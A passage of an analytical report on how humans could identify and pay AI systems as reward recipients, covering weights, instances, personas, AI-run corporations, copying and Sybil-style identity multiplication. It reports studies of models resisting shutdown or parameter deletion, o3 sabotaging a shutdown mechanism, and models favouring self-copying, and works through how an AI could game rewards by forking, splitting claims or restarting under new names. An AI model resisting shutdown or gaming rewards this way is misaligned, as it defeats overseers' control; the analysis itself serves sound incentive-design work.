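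| Candidate | How humans would recognise it | How long it lasts | What would count as paying it | Could payment influence its behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set of weights | A checksum, a short number computed from the file, matches the original | Until someone deletes the last copy; retraining produces a different file | Keeping the file, or helping any instance that runs from it | Only if instances care about the file or about one another |
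| Running instance | The operator's record of the process and its context | Until the process ends, often within minutes or hours | Something it can use before it ends | Yes, if payment is immediate; later payment comes after it has gone |
| Character | Its name, style and values in conversation | As long as some model can produce it, perhaps through several versions | Anything that serves the character's stable preferences | Yes, if the character guides the decision and counts the benefit as its own |
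| Agent with memory and tools | Its account, stored memory and activity logs | As long as someone maintains the memory, even if the model changes | Access, credits or services that it can plan to use | Yes, because it can remember earlier payments and expect more |
| Legal entity | An entry in a public register and a digital key | Until its owners or a court dissolve it | Money, property or a contractual right in its name | Only if the AIs that run it gain from what it owns |

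A reward can reach the intended recipient and still have no effect on behaviour. Suppose a company runs 1,000 instances from one set of weights and promises the weights 10 hours of human help. If the instances share the hours equally, each gets 36 seconds. If an instance misbehaves and humans cancel the whole reward, it loses only those 36 seconds if it cares just about its own share, but all 10 hours if it values help to the others as much as help to itself.

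A single instance is easier to target with a reward, but the reward may come too late. An instance that reports a security hole in a twenty-minute conversation cannot use human help that arrives a month later. Humans could save its context and restart it when the help is available, but the restarted process is the same recipient only if having the same weights and context is enough.

An agent with stored memory can learn that humans kept their earlier promises and plan around the next reward. However, its operator can edit the memory or change the model that reads it, so how long the agent lasts depends largely on the operator.

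### Conversations and characters

The philosopher David Chalmers asks what a person is talking to in a conversation with a language model. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon, 2025) lists the options Chalmers considers: the model itself, the hardware that runs it, a virtual instance spread over many machines, and a thread that links the hardware used at successive moments. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that the person is talking to a virtual entity bound to the conversation's memory thread. He calls such entities quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, leaving open whether they have real minds.

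An online shopping cart is a virtual entity of this kind. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* presents Chalmers's argument that computers around the world may handle the same cart, but the shopper still deals with a single persistent one. If the recipient of a reward is similar, humans would have to deliver the reward within the conversation that earned it. A user who opened a new conversation would meet a different recipient with no claim to the reward.

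A company that owes a reward needs to know where the interlocutor resides. Congdon thinks searching for this is futile, which may be right for someone who only wants to chat. The recipient could also disappear during an upgrade. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) describes an account in which changing the model ends the virtual instance, even if the user sees the same conversation continue.

The recipient could instead be a character, which lasts longer. The same account compares two ways of counting characters, both based on regions of a model's internal activity that correspond to a persona. An instance-persona is a stretch of one virtual instance during which the model stays in the same region. A model-persona includes all the stretches in that region across every instance of the model. If the recipient is the model-persona, helping Claude in one conversation helps the same recipient that earned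 a reward in another. Both ways of counting require persona regions to be stable and clearly separate from one another.

There is some evidence that the Assistant, the character that training a model to act as an assistant mainly shapes, has a special status. Models with this training can distinguish their own text from that of humans and other models, even from a sentence or two, while models without it cannot. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) interprets this as recognition of the Assistant. The ability might help an issuer check who wrote a request, but it identifies the character, not the particular process that earned a reward.

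A character's name is an even weaker identifier. In experiments for *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), researchers gave models not made by Anthropic a false identity, and some accepted it. They were easier to convince that they were Claude than that they were another model. The more firmly they accepted the name, the more they favoured Claude, though they may have favoured Claude already. Either way, a reward addressed to "Claude" could appeal to a model that is not Claude, and that model might sincerely claim it.

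### Who answers for an act, and whose goals produced it

The law faces a similar problem when an AI causes harm. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates it with a fictional mishap in 2030. A user lets Claude improve a slow home internet connection. Claude starts seventeen copies of itself, consults a service based on GPT-7, and sends cheap Qwen agents to examine nearby routers. Three months later, FBI agents arrive because the user's home has been connecting through a defence contractor's network. The Qwen agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the Claude instance that approved the connection. Even the number of AIs involved is hard to determine.

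Arbel and colleagues separate two questions that the investigators would have to answer. One is which human answers for an AI's act. Thin identity links the act to that person, much as banking rules link a payment to a known customer. Without that link, a court cannot ask whether the human was malicious or careless. People have a reason to hide their connection to the AIs they use, and starting another instance is far easier than stealing a human identity.

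Thick identity sorts the AIs themselves into lasting units, each with a coherent set of goals, so that humans can reward or punish the unit that acted. Arbel and colleagues think it is necessary because even a careful owner cannot foresee or supervise every decision an agent makes. They compare holding only the owner liable to a legal system that could hold Walmart liable for a murder by one of its employees, but not the employee. Walmart usually could not have known about the plan, but the employee could have prevented the murder by not committing it.

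The argument requires only that AIs pursue goals and change their behaviour when incentives change, not that they are conscious or fear punishment. An agent that finds one tool too slow will try another, and it could similarly avoid an action that would make it lose resources.

Incentives fail if they reach the wrong unit. Arbel and colleagues imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, who are so hard to tell apart that Anna gets blamed for everything. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty. If each twin is happy as long as either gets what she wants, Anna will gladly confess to Betty's crimes and hand over her own property to keep it from Betty's victims. To deter twins like these, the law has to punish both.

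Rewards can fail in the same ways. If humans reward Anna when Betty behaves well, Betty has no reason to behave unless she cares about Anna. If the twins share a goal and 10 hours of human work are enough to achieve it, withholding Betty's ration has no effect as long as Anna still receives hers. An issuer would have to treat the twins as two recipients in the first case and one in the second.

The right unit therefore depends on what the goals refer to. Someone who wants to climb Kilimanjaro is not satisfied when a friend climbs it. Similarly, an instance that wants to help users itself may regard another instance as a rival for the same resources. If it only wants users to get help, the two can work as one unit. Arbel and colleagues doubt that Anthropic's promise to keep model weights will necessarily make models accept shutdown, because if the goals belong to an instance, a conversation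 or a group of cooperating agents, keeping the weights may preserve the wrong thing.

In practice, goals are hard to trace. A swarm may contain many instances of one model or a coalition of several models, and some members may last only seconds. An agent may gradually receive new weights, prompts and memories until none of its original parts remain. Researchers cannot yet reliably read a model's goals from its weights, and two systems can behave alike for different reasons.

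### What models count as themselves

Developers can at least ask models what they identify with and see whether the answer affects the models' choices. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained new versions of five models whose weights are public: Gemma-4-31B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and Muse-Glimmer-30B. Each version learned from 1,200 short questions and answers that identified it with its weights, its running process, its model family, its goal or its preferences. The definition for the weights version began "You ARE your weight file". Hao and Ho filtered out wishes, intentions and value judgments, so the answers described what the model was but not what it should protect.

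They then told each model that it worked as a record checker and that a proposed change needed its approval. One proposal was to replace its parameters and delete every copy of the old ones. Others were to end its process, retire its model series, or replace its objective or preferences. Both the old and new arrangements met the team's requirements, so the model had no work-related reason to refuse. They presented each proposal to each version 64 times.

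Even before the identity training, the models rejected some proposals much more often than others. Averaged over the five models, the rejection rate among answers that reached a decision was 97% for new preferences, 69% for a new objective, 53% for new parameters, 39% for the retirement of their series, and 29% for the end of their process. The models varied widely, and Gemma rejected the end of its process every time, while gpt-oss and DeepSeek never did. The results for gpt-oss are less reliable because it often declined to answer, and it reached a decision about its parameters only 9 times out of 64.

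A model might have rejected the new preferences out of caution rather than self-protection, because the proposal did not say what they would be.

Training a model to identify with its weights raised its rejection of new parameters from 53% to 71%. Rejections rose from 29% to 62% in the process version and from 39% to 82% in the family version, stayed at 69% in the goal version, and fell from 97% to 91% in the preference version. Hao and Ho report different changes from the original models, including increases of 45 percentage points for weights and 24 for preferences. Those figures do not match the rates they list for each model, but they are close to the gaps between each trained version and the other four. The training made the versions protect different things, but only three of the five became more protective than the original models.

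Hao and Ho also described a second deployment with the same parameters, memories, objective, preferences and tools, and asked, "Is that deployment you, or a different individual?" The original models said it was them in fewer than 1% of answers, compared with 70% for the weights version, 83% for the preference version and 0% for the process version.

The versions also differed on whether they would accept a replacement. The weights version approved its own shutdown and the deletion of its parameters in 74% of answers when an identical deployment was going to take over, but in only 18% when the replacement was an unrelated system. The process version approved in 11% and 5% of answers, respectively. A promise to keep an identical copy running might therefore persuade the weights version to accept shutdown, but would probably have little effect on the process version.

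A sixth version learned to identify with its weights together with its tools, access and memory, which is close to the agent in the table. Depending on the model, it recognised the identical deployment as itself in 85% to 100% of answers. It rejected the deletion of its parameters less consistently, in 19% to 70% of answers. This makes sense if the parameters are only part of what it has learned to call itself.

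These results suggest that developers could train a model to identify with whichever unit is easiest to reward. But a model that identifies with something copyable may also favor making more copies. Four of the trained versions approved an unnecessary copy of their own deployment in 42% to 53% of answers, compared with 24% for the process version and 15% for the original models. The increase appeared in four of the five models. The fifth, Gemma, approved 69% of such copies before the training and far fewer afterwards.

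The training also affected how models treated their successors. When they could choose how to configure a more capable replacement, the original models had it follow the human operator in 96% of answers. The family, goal and preference versions trained the replacement to see itself as their continuation in 43% to 48% of answers. A model that sees its successor this way might accept a reward given to the successor as a reward for its own work, even though the successor had done nothing to earn it.

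All of these answers came from hypothetical choices, and none of the models had tools to act on its decision. Hao and Ho trained each version only once. They also offered no rewards, so the experiment cannot show whether rewarding the unit a model identifies with would improve the model's behaviour.

Models' actions provide some evidence. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. It resisted less when the instructions said to let "the machine" be shut down than when they said "yourself". Models that already resisted did so more when warned that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again. Arbel and colleagues infer that some models care about their copies, but the warning also made shutdown sound more serious, which could have affected the models for other reasons.

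A model's identity may change without any training. Hao and Ho describe work by Douglas, Kulveit and colleagues (2026), who suggested different identities to models through system prompts, the standing instructions an operator gives a model. Douglas and colleagues argue that changing what a model regards as itself can affect its behaviour as much as changing its goals. If so, an operator could rewrite the prompt after a model accepted an offer, and the model that received the payment might no longer value it.

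### The Algorithmic Corporation

Arbel and colleagues propose a way to create recipients without first finding out which AIs share goals. An Algorithmic Corporation, or A-corp, would be a company that AIs run and identifiable humans own. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. A public register would list its owners. They would normally risk only what they had invested, but courts could hold them personally liable in cases such as fraud.

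The owner would give an AI manager a private key that serves as the company's secure certificate. The law would treat anything signed with that key as an act of the company. The manager could also give other AIs tokens, meaning digital permissions limited in purpose, value or duration. In the internet example, one Claude instance might be allowed to inspect network settings but not change them, while another could spend up to $100. A bank would check the signature and the limits but not need to know whether the same instance had signed yesterday's payment.

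This solves thin identity fairly directly, because investigators can trace a signature to a company and its owners. Thick identity depends on what Arbel and colleagues call the resource constraint thesis. An AI needs resources to achieve any goal, and it cannot run without computing power. An AI that manages an A-corp therefore has a strong reason to protect the company's property.

Suppose one Claude instance holds a company's master key and wants to book a flight to Istanbul, while another wants one to Copenhagen. If the first shares the key, the second can spend the company's money on its own flight. The law would offer no remedy because it recognises only the company, not the AIs inside it. The first instance would do better to give the second a small task, such as comparing taxi prices, and expand its permissions only if it proves trustworthy. The first instance might give an exact copy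 of itself full control immediately, but only if the two would be equally happy for either to achieve the goal.

Managers will sometimes choose badly. Arbel and colleagues expect rival managers in the resulting companies to race to spend each company's money until it can no longer pay for computing power. The surviving companies should mostly be those whose managers share a set of goals. The law could then fine an A-corp, and the AIs in control should respond, even if nobody knows how many there are. Arbel and colleagues describe A-corps as "markets for personal identity".

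They doubt that voluntary registration would be enough, partly because someone buying illegal goods may prefer an anonymous seller. Eventually, they would require any AI taking economically significant actions to do so through an A-corp, and would require businesses to check the credentials of AIs they deal with.

The claim that AIs would sort themselves by goal rests mainly on comparisons with human firms. Arbel and colleagues also offer an online simulation of language models responding to legal incentives, but it does not test whether AIs would form coherent companies. Human firms can survive for years with managers who want different things, especially if money keeps coming in, and a reliable monthly reward might keep a badly matched group of AIs together in the same way.

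If the reward is computing time, managers have a good reason to exclude AIs with other goals, because a newcomer could use it up. Stored weights create much less pressure to exclude them, since a newcomer cannot spend the weights on a different project. The rewards that are hardest to trade may therefore do the least to sort AIs into units with shared goals.

### When the corporation changes hands

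An A-corp would let AIs hold and enforce a right to human help without relying on a separate trustee. But suppose each of the ten AIs in the earlier example has its own A-corp, and humans give each company 10 hours a month. An AI that wants 60 hours could then get them by gaining control of five more companies, without buying any hours.

Arbel and colleagues expect A-corps to change owners. A change would take effect only when the public register records it, but they propose no limit on resale and do not discuss takeovers. Because the owners must be humans, one A-corp could not openly buy another, but one person could buy all six and give the same AI the key to each. An issuer could see this in the register and stop the rewards under a change-of-control clause like PPG's. A buyer who persuaded five friends to act as owners would be harder to catch.

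Human ownership can be a problem even without a sale. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that an owner could take all of a company's assets as dividends and close it. They think the owner of a successful A-corp might instead give its AIs a kind of salary by letting them use some of the assets for their own goals. But if the owner can take the reward, the AI has only as much security as the owner chooses to give it. An issuer would need to prevent the owner from taking the hours, perhaps by allowing only the company's AIs to use them and forbidding the owner to replace those AIs.

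Control of a company could also change without any change of owner. The manager could share the master key with an AI that controls another company, as can happen with an account that holds a soulbound token, and the register would show no change. A seller that gives up its only company has no legal place to keep the price, but the buyer could let it use some of the combined resources. For example, the seller might hand over a company that receives 10 hours a month and keep the use of 3. Arbel and colleagues expect A-corps to pay subordinate AIs in much this way, so this could look like ordinary employment.

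Tokens would make renting even easier. A manager may issue them to other A-corps, so a token that allows another company to book 10 hours would lease out the whole ration. Arbel and colleagues suggest recording the limits of each permission in the public register. The reward's issuer could therefore refuse tokens and accept only requests signed with the master key. The other company could get around this by sending its requests to the manager, which would sign them as its own.

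A reward for each company also gives AIs with shared goals a reason to register separately. Six AIs would receive 10 hours in total if they shared one A-corp, and 60 if each had its own. Arbel and colleagues expect the cost of registering and capitalizing each company to discourage unnecessary ones. They point out that AT&T has not divided itself into millions of subsidiaries. But AT&T does not receive a reward for each subsidiary. If a new A-corp costs 50 to set up and its monthly ration is worth 10, the ration covers the setup cost in five months.

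## How copying and forking multiply the recipient

Copying an AI takes only disk space and a few commands, without the money and paperwork needed to register a company. The files included with the copy determine how much of the original's reward it can claim.

A copy of the weights alone has the original's skills and habits but no record of any deal. A copy that also includes the original's stored memory remembers the deal and any agreed password. If that memory contains an account's private key, the copy can also sign for the account. A secret is left out of the copy only if the AI can use it but not read it, for instance because separate hardware holds it.

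A shared key does not create extra reward. The account still receives 10 hours a month, which the two programs have to share or compete for. The total changes when the copy gets its own account, which some developers want to make routine. The forum post *ERC-8171 Assigned + Developer Resources* describes ERC-8170, a proposed Ethereum standard for agents that hold their own keys. The standard includes a cloning operation because its developers expect people to sell copies of an agent while the original keeps working. Each clone receives its own account and starts without the original's certificates, but inherits a record of its lineage.

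An issuer that pays every account would pay every clone. It could use the lineage record to recognise related agents, but someone who copies the files without using the standard leaves no such record.

### Four rules for paying copies

Suppose one of the ten AIs makes 13 copies of itself, so there is now a family of 14 alongside the nine other AIs. The issuer could reward every copy, reward only the original, divide one ration among the family, or reward whichever copy claims first.

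| Rule | Total hours issued | Hours for the family | Hours for each member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay every copy from a fixed pool | 100 | 60.9 | 4.35 |
| Pay every copy 10 hours | 230 | 140 | 10 |
| Pay only the original | 100 | 10 | 10 for the original, none for the rest |
| Divide one ration | 100 | 10 | 0.71 |
| Pay the first to claim | 100 | 10 | 10 for the fastest, none for the rest |

If humans divide a fixed pool of 100 hours equally among all identities, the family gets 14 of 23 shares, or about 61 hours. That is just over the 60 hours it needs to dictate terms, and a family of 13 would fall short. The other nine AIs' combined holdings drop from 90 hours to about 39, although none of them has sold anything.

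If humans have instead promised 10 hours to each identity, they now owe 230 hours a month. They owe the family alone 140 hours, which is more than the original supply. If they can work only 100 hours, they would have to honour each claim in part, and each identity would again get 4.35 hours.

The other AIs could respond by copying themselves too. If all ten become families of 14, each family is back to 10 hours but has 14 programs to run. Gordon Tullock's 1980 model of contests shows where such a race can end. Suppose each identity costs the equivalent of c hours a month to run. A family with n identities, facing m others, then gains

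100n/(n + m) − cn.

When each of the ten families chooses its best n given the others' choices, they all settle on n = 9/c. At c = 0.5, each family has 18 identities and uses the equivalent of 9 hours to get 10. Lowering c would not reduce the waste, because families would make more copies.

Rewarding only the original ends the race, but the issuer has to know which program is the original, and identical files don't show which came first. Companies also move models between machines by copying the files and deleting the old ones, so a strict rule would cancel the reward the first time the original was moved. Even if the issuer can rely on the operator's records, the 13 unrewarded copies have no reward to lose. If one of them cares only about its own hours, the reward gives it no reason to report a security hole it finds.

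Dividing one ration gives each of the 14 about 43 minutes, which leaves each member little to lose by misbehaving. Each share shrinks further whenever the operator starts another copy, whether or not the AI wanted one. Dividing the ration may not even remove the incentive to copy. In Forethought's formula with α at 0.1 per hour, 10 hours are worth 0.63 to a single AI, while ten copies with one hour each get 0.095, for a total of 0.95. An AI that wants to maximize its copies' combined satisfaction would therefore make the copies.

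If all the copies sign with the same key, the simplest rule to run is to give the reward to the first copy that claims it. This is because the account releases the reward only once, and the issuer doesn't need to know how many programs can use the account. But if 14 equally fast copies race to claim the hours, each has a 1 in 14 chance of getting them, and the copy that earned them by cooperating will probably get nothing. Each copy also has to claim as early as possible, even if the help would be more useful to it later. A thief who has copied the key can also join the race.

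If the copies open new accounts and pose as unrelated AIs, the issuer will reward all of them whichever rule it has chosen. The issuer also has to decide when a fork stops counting as part of the original AI's family. A fork that has worked separately for two years and has its own memories looks more like a new recipient than an exact copy does. But if every fork gets a full ration after two years, an AI that plans ahead can make 13 copies now, and each will qualify in two years.

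### Dividing to multiply a claim

Philosophers discussed people who divide long before anyone proposed paying AIs. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined surgeons transplanting the two halves of a person's brain into two bodies. Both resulting people have the original's memories and character. The original cannot be identical to both, since they are two different people, and neither is a better candidate than the other. Parfit concluded that what matters in survival is relation R, the psychological links between an earlier person and a later one, rather than identity. One person can have those links to two successors.

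If someone copies an AI after humans promise it a reward, both copies have relation R to the AI that received the promise. Parfit's view therefore gives little support to a rule that rewards only the original. His view doesn't settle whether humans owe each copy a full reward or half of one.

David Lewis tried to preserve personal identity through division by arguing that two people were present all along and shared one body until they separated. In *Utility Monsters for the Fission Age*, Briggs and Nolan (2015) apply this "multiple occupancy" view to dividing a pie. Six people each expect a slice worth 32 units of enjoyment, and each further slice is worth half as much as the one before, so a whole pie is worth 63 to one person. One of the six announces that doctors will divide him into 100 people next week. If those 100 people already share his body, giving him the whole pie means the other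 five lose 160 units and the hundred gain 3,100. Anyone who wants to maximize total welfare, counted person by person, must give him the pie. The benefit does not have to last until the division, because all 100 people enjoy the pie now.

An AI could make the same argument and ask for 14 rations because it will be 14 AIs next month. Lewis's method of counting would block this, because he counted people as one for as long as they share a body. Briggs and Nolan do not think this solves the problem for the person dividing the pie, because the goal of a moral theory should be to make the world better over all of time. They find it more promising to measure the welfare of momentary stages of people, so that one mouthful counts once however many people will later remember it. An issuer has a narrower task and can count only the AIs that exist when it gives the reward, so an AI would have to make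 the copies before it could claim for them.

Briggs and Nolan also describe a machine that divides a dying patient into two people, each with a bit more than half the welfare the patient would otherwise have had. Someone who maximises total welfare would have to keep repeating the procedure, even though every resulting person would have been better off without it. Noonan (2023), replying to Ross in *Fission, Self-Interest and Commonsense Ethics*, denies that Ross has shown that multiple occupancy has counterintuitive implications for ethics.

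Counting recipients on the day of payment is also open to manipulation, because an AI can choose how many copies of itself exist that day. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, call an AI that can divide and merge at will a "fission-fusion monster". In their example, a single AI divides into a million on 1 November, and each of the million applies for unemployment benefits and receives a cookie. On 2 November they all vote for the same candidate, and on 3 November they merge back into one AI, which has all million cookies.

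Schwitzgebel and Garza use this case to argue against the principle of "one cookie and one vote for each". The principle does avoid giving anything extra to a being that enjoys cookies more than everyone else. In *Strange Intelligence* (2026), Schwitzgebel extends the problem to individual rights in general, because they require persons to be stable and countable.

A monthly ration would be easy to exploit in this way. An AI would need its 13 copies only on the day the humans count recipients, and could delete them once they had booked their hours. Counting recipients on random days would make this harder, as would requiring an identity to exist for some months before it receives anything. Neither measure would stop an AI that had the resources to run the copies all the time.

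### False identities and real copies

Computer scientists have studied a similar problem in networks where anyone can open an account. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), John Douceur examined how to detect when one party controls many accounts and no trusted authority verifies identities. One approach is to give every account a task that uses computing power, storage or bandwidth. Douceur showed that a party with 14 times the resources of the weakest honest participant can still pass as 14 participants. If the accounts do not all have to perform the task at the same time, one machine can do it for any number of them. He concluded that without a central authority, a network can rule out false identities only under unrealistic assumptions about everyone's resources and coordination.

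A human issuer can act as the central authority that Douceur's network lacks, such as by requiring each AI's operator to register in person. But copies are harder to exclude than false identities. If one program runs 14 accounts, the issuer can try to show that the other 13 participants don't exist. But if 14 copies run the accounts, each is a separate program that can do the task, hold its own conversation and keep its own memory of the month. The issuer would correctly find 14 programs with any test of whether they exist, and would still have to decide how many recipients to count them as.

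Bidders can also gain by using false names when the issuer sells rewards by auction. Makoto Yokoo, Yuko Sakurai and Shigeo Matsubara examined this in *The Effect of False-Name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions* (2004), which covers auctions where people can bid for bundles of goods. One well-known design gives the goods to the bidders who value them most and charges each winner for the loss its participation causes the others. Under this design, nobody can gain by misstating a value as long as each bidder uses one name.

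Suppose humans auction two hours of work and charge each winner the value that the other bidders lose because of its bid. AI A values each hour at 6, while AI B needs both hours for a task and values the pair at 8. If A bids under its own name, it wins both hours and pays 8. If A instead bids 6 for one hour under each of two names, both names win. The first name pays 2, because the other bidders would get a value of 8 without its bid (B would win both hours) and get 6 with it (the second name wins one hour). The second name pays 2 for the same reason, so A gets both hours for 4 instead of 8.

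Yokoo and his coauthors proved that no auction of this type can always give the goods to the bidders who value them most without giving someone a reason to use false names. Rules that resist splitting must therefore give up some efficiency.

### Copies that share a goal

Whether 14 copies should count as one recipient depends largely on how they treat one another. Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) considers this for emulations, software that imitates particular human brains. He expected competition to favour superorganisms, groups of related emulations whose members are willing to sacrifice themselves for shared aims. An operator could save an emulation when it was rested and alert, then repeatedly copy that state, run the copy on a short task, and delete the copy. Members of a superorganism would accept this, while emulations that cared about themselves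 would rather escape. Shulman applied the argument to intelligent software in general in a seminar, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence* (2010).

A copy willing to be deleted for the group's aims would be unlikely to object to spending its 10 hours on them. Fourteen such copies would pool 140 hours without any transfer, payment or hidden agreement. Each would keep its token in its own account and use only its own hours, and it would lose nothing because it wants the same result as the others.

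Paying a holder to report the plan would help only if the bounty were worth more to the family than the plan. If humans withheld one member's ration, the family would lose a fourteenth of its hours, and the member at fault would lose no more than the others.

Shulman also thought a superorganism could limit its own reproduction to keep its profits high, without courts to enforce the limit. A family of copies could withhold human hours from other AIs in the same way. Copies that share the family's goal would not be tempted to secretly break the agreement for their own gain, as members of an ordinary cartel can be.

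### Copies that compete

Copies that each care only about themselves compete for the same hours. Humans can reward or punish them separately, and one may report another for a bounty. An AI that cares only about itself would also have less reason to make copies.

Let w be the weight an AI gives to an hour that a copy receives, where 1 means it values the hour as its own and 0 means it does not care. With the fixed pool, making 13 copies cuts the original's own ration from 10 hours to 4.35, a loss of 5.65. The copies receive 56.5 hours between them. Leaving aside running costs, copying is worthwhile if

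56.5w > 5.65, or w > 0.1.

The original loses one hour for every ten that its copies gain, however many copies it makes, so the threshold would stay at 0.1. With 1,000 AIs in the market instead of ten, the threshold would be 0.001. If humans give 10 hours to every identity, the original loses nothing, so any concern for its copies is enough to make copying worthwhile. An issuer can therefore rely on rivalry to limit copying only if the AI cares almost nothing about its copies.

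An AI may also care about the copies made from it without those copies caring about each other. Shulman distinguishes an emulation's "copy-descendants" from its "copy-siblings", which come from the same ancestor. If A makes B and C and cares equally about both, A will want B and C to care equally about each other, and Shulman expects A to train them to do so. An AI with any influence over its copies' training could do the same, so that copies that would otherwise be rivals pool their hours.

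Copies with different experiences may develop different values, so a family of copies that pools its hours in January could be competing for them by June. Shulman suggests that members of a superorganism would agree to be deleted after a limited time to prevent this divergence. If an operator regularly replaces long-running copies with fresh ones from the same saved state, the issuer should expect the family to stay united.

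### Telling the two apart

The easiest way to test whether copies identify with one another is to ask them, but Hao and Ho's experiments showed that the answers depend heavily on training. A model that calls another program "me" also may not give up anything for it.

Human opinion is also divided. Shulman cites a 2009 survey of philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought the person dies. The question did not cover two copies existing at the same time.

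A choice that requires the copy to give something up would be better evidence. A developer could offer a copy either one hour for itself or x hours for another copy, and raise x until the copy chooses the second option. A copy that switches at x = 1.1 values an hour for the other copy at about 0.9 of its own, while one that still refuses at x = 10 values it at less than a tenth.

The result could mislead if both copies face the same choice, because each can expect an exact duplicate to decide as it does. At x = 2, a completely selfish copy might therefore give the hours away, expecting to get two hours back instead of keeping one. The developer could avoid this by letting only one copy choose and making clear that the other can never return the favour. The copy might still guess that it was being tested and choose whatever it thought the developer wanted to see.

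The issuer could also use the rewards to test whether a copy is a rival to the others or shares the family's goal. It could withhold 10 hours from one copy in some months and spread the same cut across the whole family in others. A rival should respond much more strongly when it bears the whole loss, while a copy that shares the family's goal should respond about equally to both.

Shulman proposes testing a saved brain emulation with staged situations, exhaustive psychological tests and direct inspection of its software. The results would apply to every copy made from that saved state, at least at first. Brain emulations do not yet exist, and he reports no such experiments. Until someone has run these tests on a particular AI model, an issuer worried about cornering would be safer to assume that the model's copies will pool their hours.

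### Starting again under a new name

An AI that can get a second identity can abandon its first, so withdrawing a reward deters misbehaviour only if the AI cannot collect it again under another name.

Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model an agent that sells services and has a public record, made up of an average rating and a measure of how much evidence supports it. A better or longer record brings the agent more business, v, which is at most 1 in the calculations below. In each period the agent can serve its customers honestly and earn a fee f on that business. Or it can cheat by keeping a larger fraction θ of what customers have entrusted to it, then pay a restart cost R and begin again with a small amount of business v₀. The discount factor β is the weight given to next period's earnings relative to this period's.

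The comparison is simplest if records change so slowly that the agent's business stays roughly constant. Honesty for ever is then worth fv/(1 − β). If the agent would be honest after restarting, cheating once is better when

θv − R + βfv₀/(1 − β) > fv/(1 − β).

Gatta and colleagues use θ = 0.7, f = 0.06, R = 0.05 and v₀ = 0.01 as their baseline. With β at 0.9, an agent with little business (v = 0.2) gets 0.12 from honesty and about 0.10 from cheating, so it stays honest. At v = 1, it gets 0.60 from honesty and about 0.66 from cheating. A good reputation gives the agent more to lose, but it also leads customers to trust it with more that it could steal. The agent would therefore stay honest while building its reputation and cheat once its business passed about 0.45.

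Patience can reverse this. When β is 0.95, honesty is worth 1.2 to the agent with the most business, about twice as much as cheating, and it is the better choice at every level. In general, if restart costs stay the same, the temptation to cheat grows with reputation when θ is greater than f/(1 − β).

Customers can also require a stake, which the agent loses if it cheats. Suppose the stake is 10% of the business, and tying up that money costs the agent 3% of the stake each period. At β = 0.9 and v = 1, the payoff from cheating falls to about 0.56 and the payoff from honesty to 0.57, so the agent now stays honest. The stake costs the honest agent 0.03 even when nobody cheats. Gatta and colleagues also find that larger stakes never increase honest agents' effort and may reduce it. If tying up money is expensive enough, a larger stake can increase the temptation to cheat for agents with a lot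 of business, though within the limits of the model it does not turn an honest agent into a cheat.

In the simulations, forcing a cheating agent to start again under a new name generally deterred cheating better than letting it keep its old name with a lower rating. An agent that keeps its name also keeps the length of its record, which customers value. A new name deters cheating only because an agent using one gets so little business at first.

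For the ten AIs, v₀ depends on how humans treat newcomers. If every new identity immediately gets its full 10 hours, an AI can misbehave, register again and lose almost nothing. An issuer could make newcomers wait six months, so that an AI that started again would lose 60 hours. Honest newcomers would have to wait too, a kind of burden that Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick described in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001). A cheat would also lose little if it could easily start again elsewhere, as may be true of an agent with an ERC-8004 identity, which need not be traceable to a known person.

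Copying weakens the waiting period further. Gatta and colleagues model one identity at a time, but an AI could register 13 copies early and let them all build up records at the same time. If it always has a spare identity with business of 0.2 and cheats with a new one each period, it makes 0.7 × 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.09 a period, ignoring the cost of preparing the spares. An honest agent with the best possible reputation makes only 0.06. The 10% stake no longer deters cheating, which still makes 0.07 a period, compared with 0.057 for honesty.

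Requiring a deposit for each new identity would do more to discourage spare identities. Copying a program does not copy its money, so 14 identities would need 14 deposits. However, an AI that was already rich could pay them more easily than the nine AIs it was trying to exclude.

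## Technical means of keeping one holder

A deposit limits how many identities an AI can afford, but it does not stop several copies from sharing one identity, because any program that can read the private key can duplicate it. *Digital Signets* (Dwork, Lotspiech and Naor, 1996), a paper on software, films and music, makes the general point that without tamper-proof hardware, no cryptographic method can securely stop legitimate buyers from passing on what they bought, because they need access to it to use it.

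Designers who want a key to have only one holder therefore need something besides secrecy. They can make the key burdensome to share, lock it in a device, use a shared record to limit it to one use, or store it in a quantum state that the laws of physics prevent anyone from copying. They also have to decide whether to prevent duplication, where two programs can use the key at once, or a handover, where one holder gives it up to another. A banknote, for example, is hard to duplicate but easy to hand over.

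### Making a secret expensive to share

Dwork and colleagues proposed a scheme in which a buyer unlocks the content with a short number from the seller and some of the buyer's own sensitive information, such as a credit card number. To give someone else access, the buyer has to reveal that information or send about as much data as the seller did.

A whole film was hard to send in 1996, but an hour of spoken advice from a human takes much less data. At 150 words a minute, it comes to 9,000 words, or about 50 kilobytes of text. An AI could send that to a buyer almost instantly without revealing any secret.

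*An Efficient System for Non-transferable Anonymous Credentials with Optional Anonymity Revocation* (Camenisch and Lysyanskaya, 2001) is about credentials that let people prove they are entitled to something, such as a subscription, without revealing who they are. People could easily lend such credentials to friends. Earlier designers had discouraged this by linking each credential to a valuable secret from outside the system, such as the key to the user's bank account, but not every user has such a secret.

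Camenisch and Lysyanskaya's alternative is all-or-nothing sharing, in which a user who lends one credential gives away all the others too. The system encrypts the user's secret keys under one another in a loop, so anyone with one key can unlock the rest. They also designed a single-use credential. If a user presents it twice, the organisation checking it can then use everything else the user holds.

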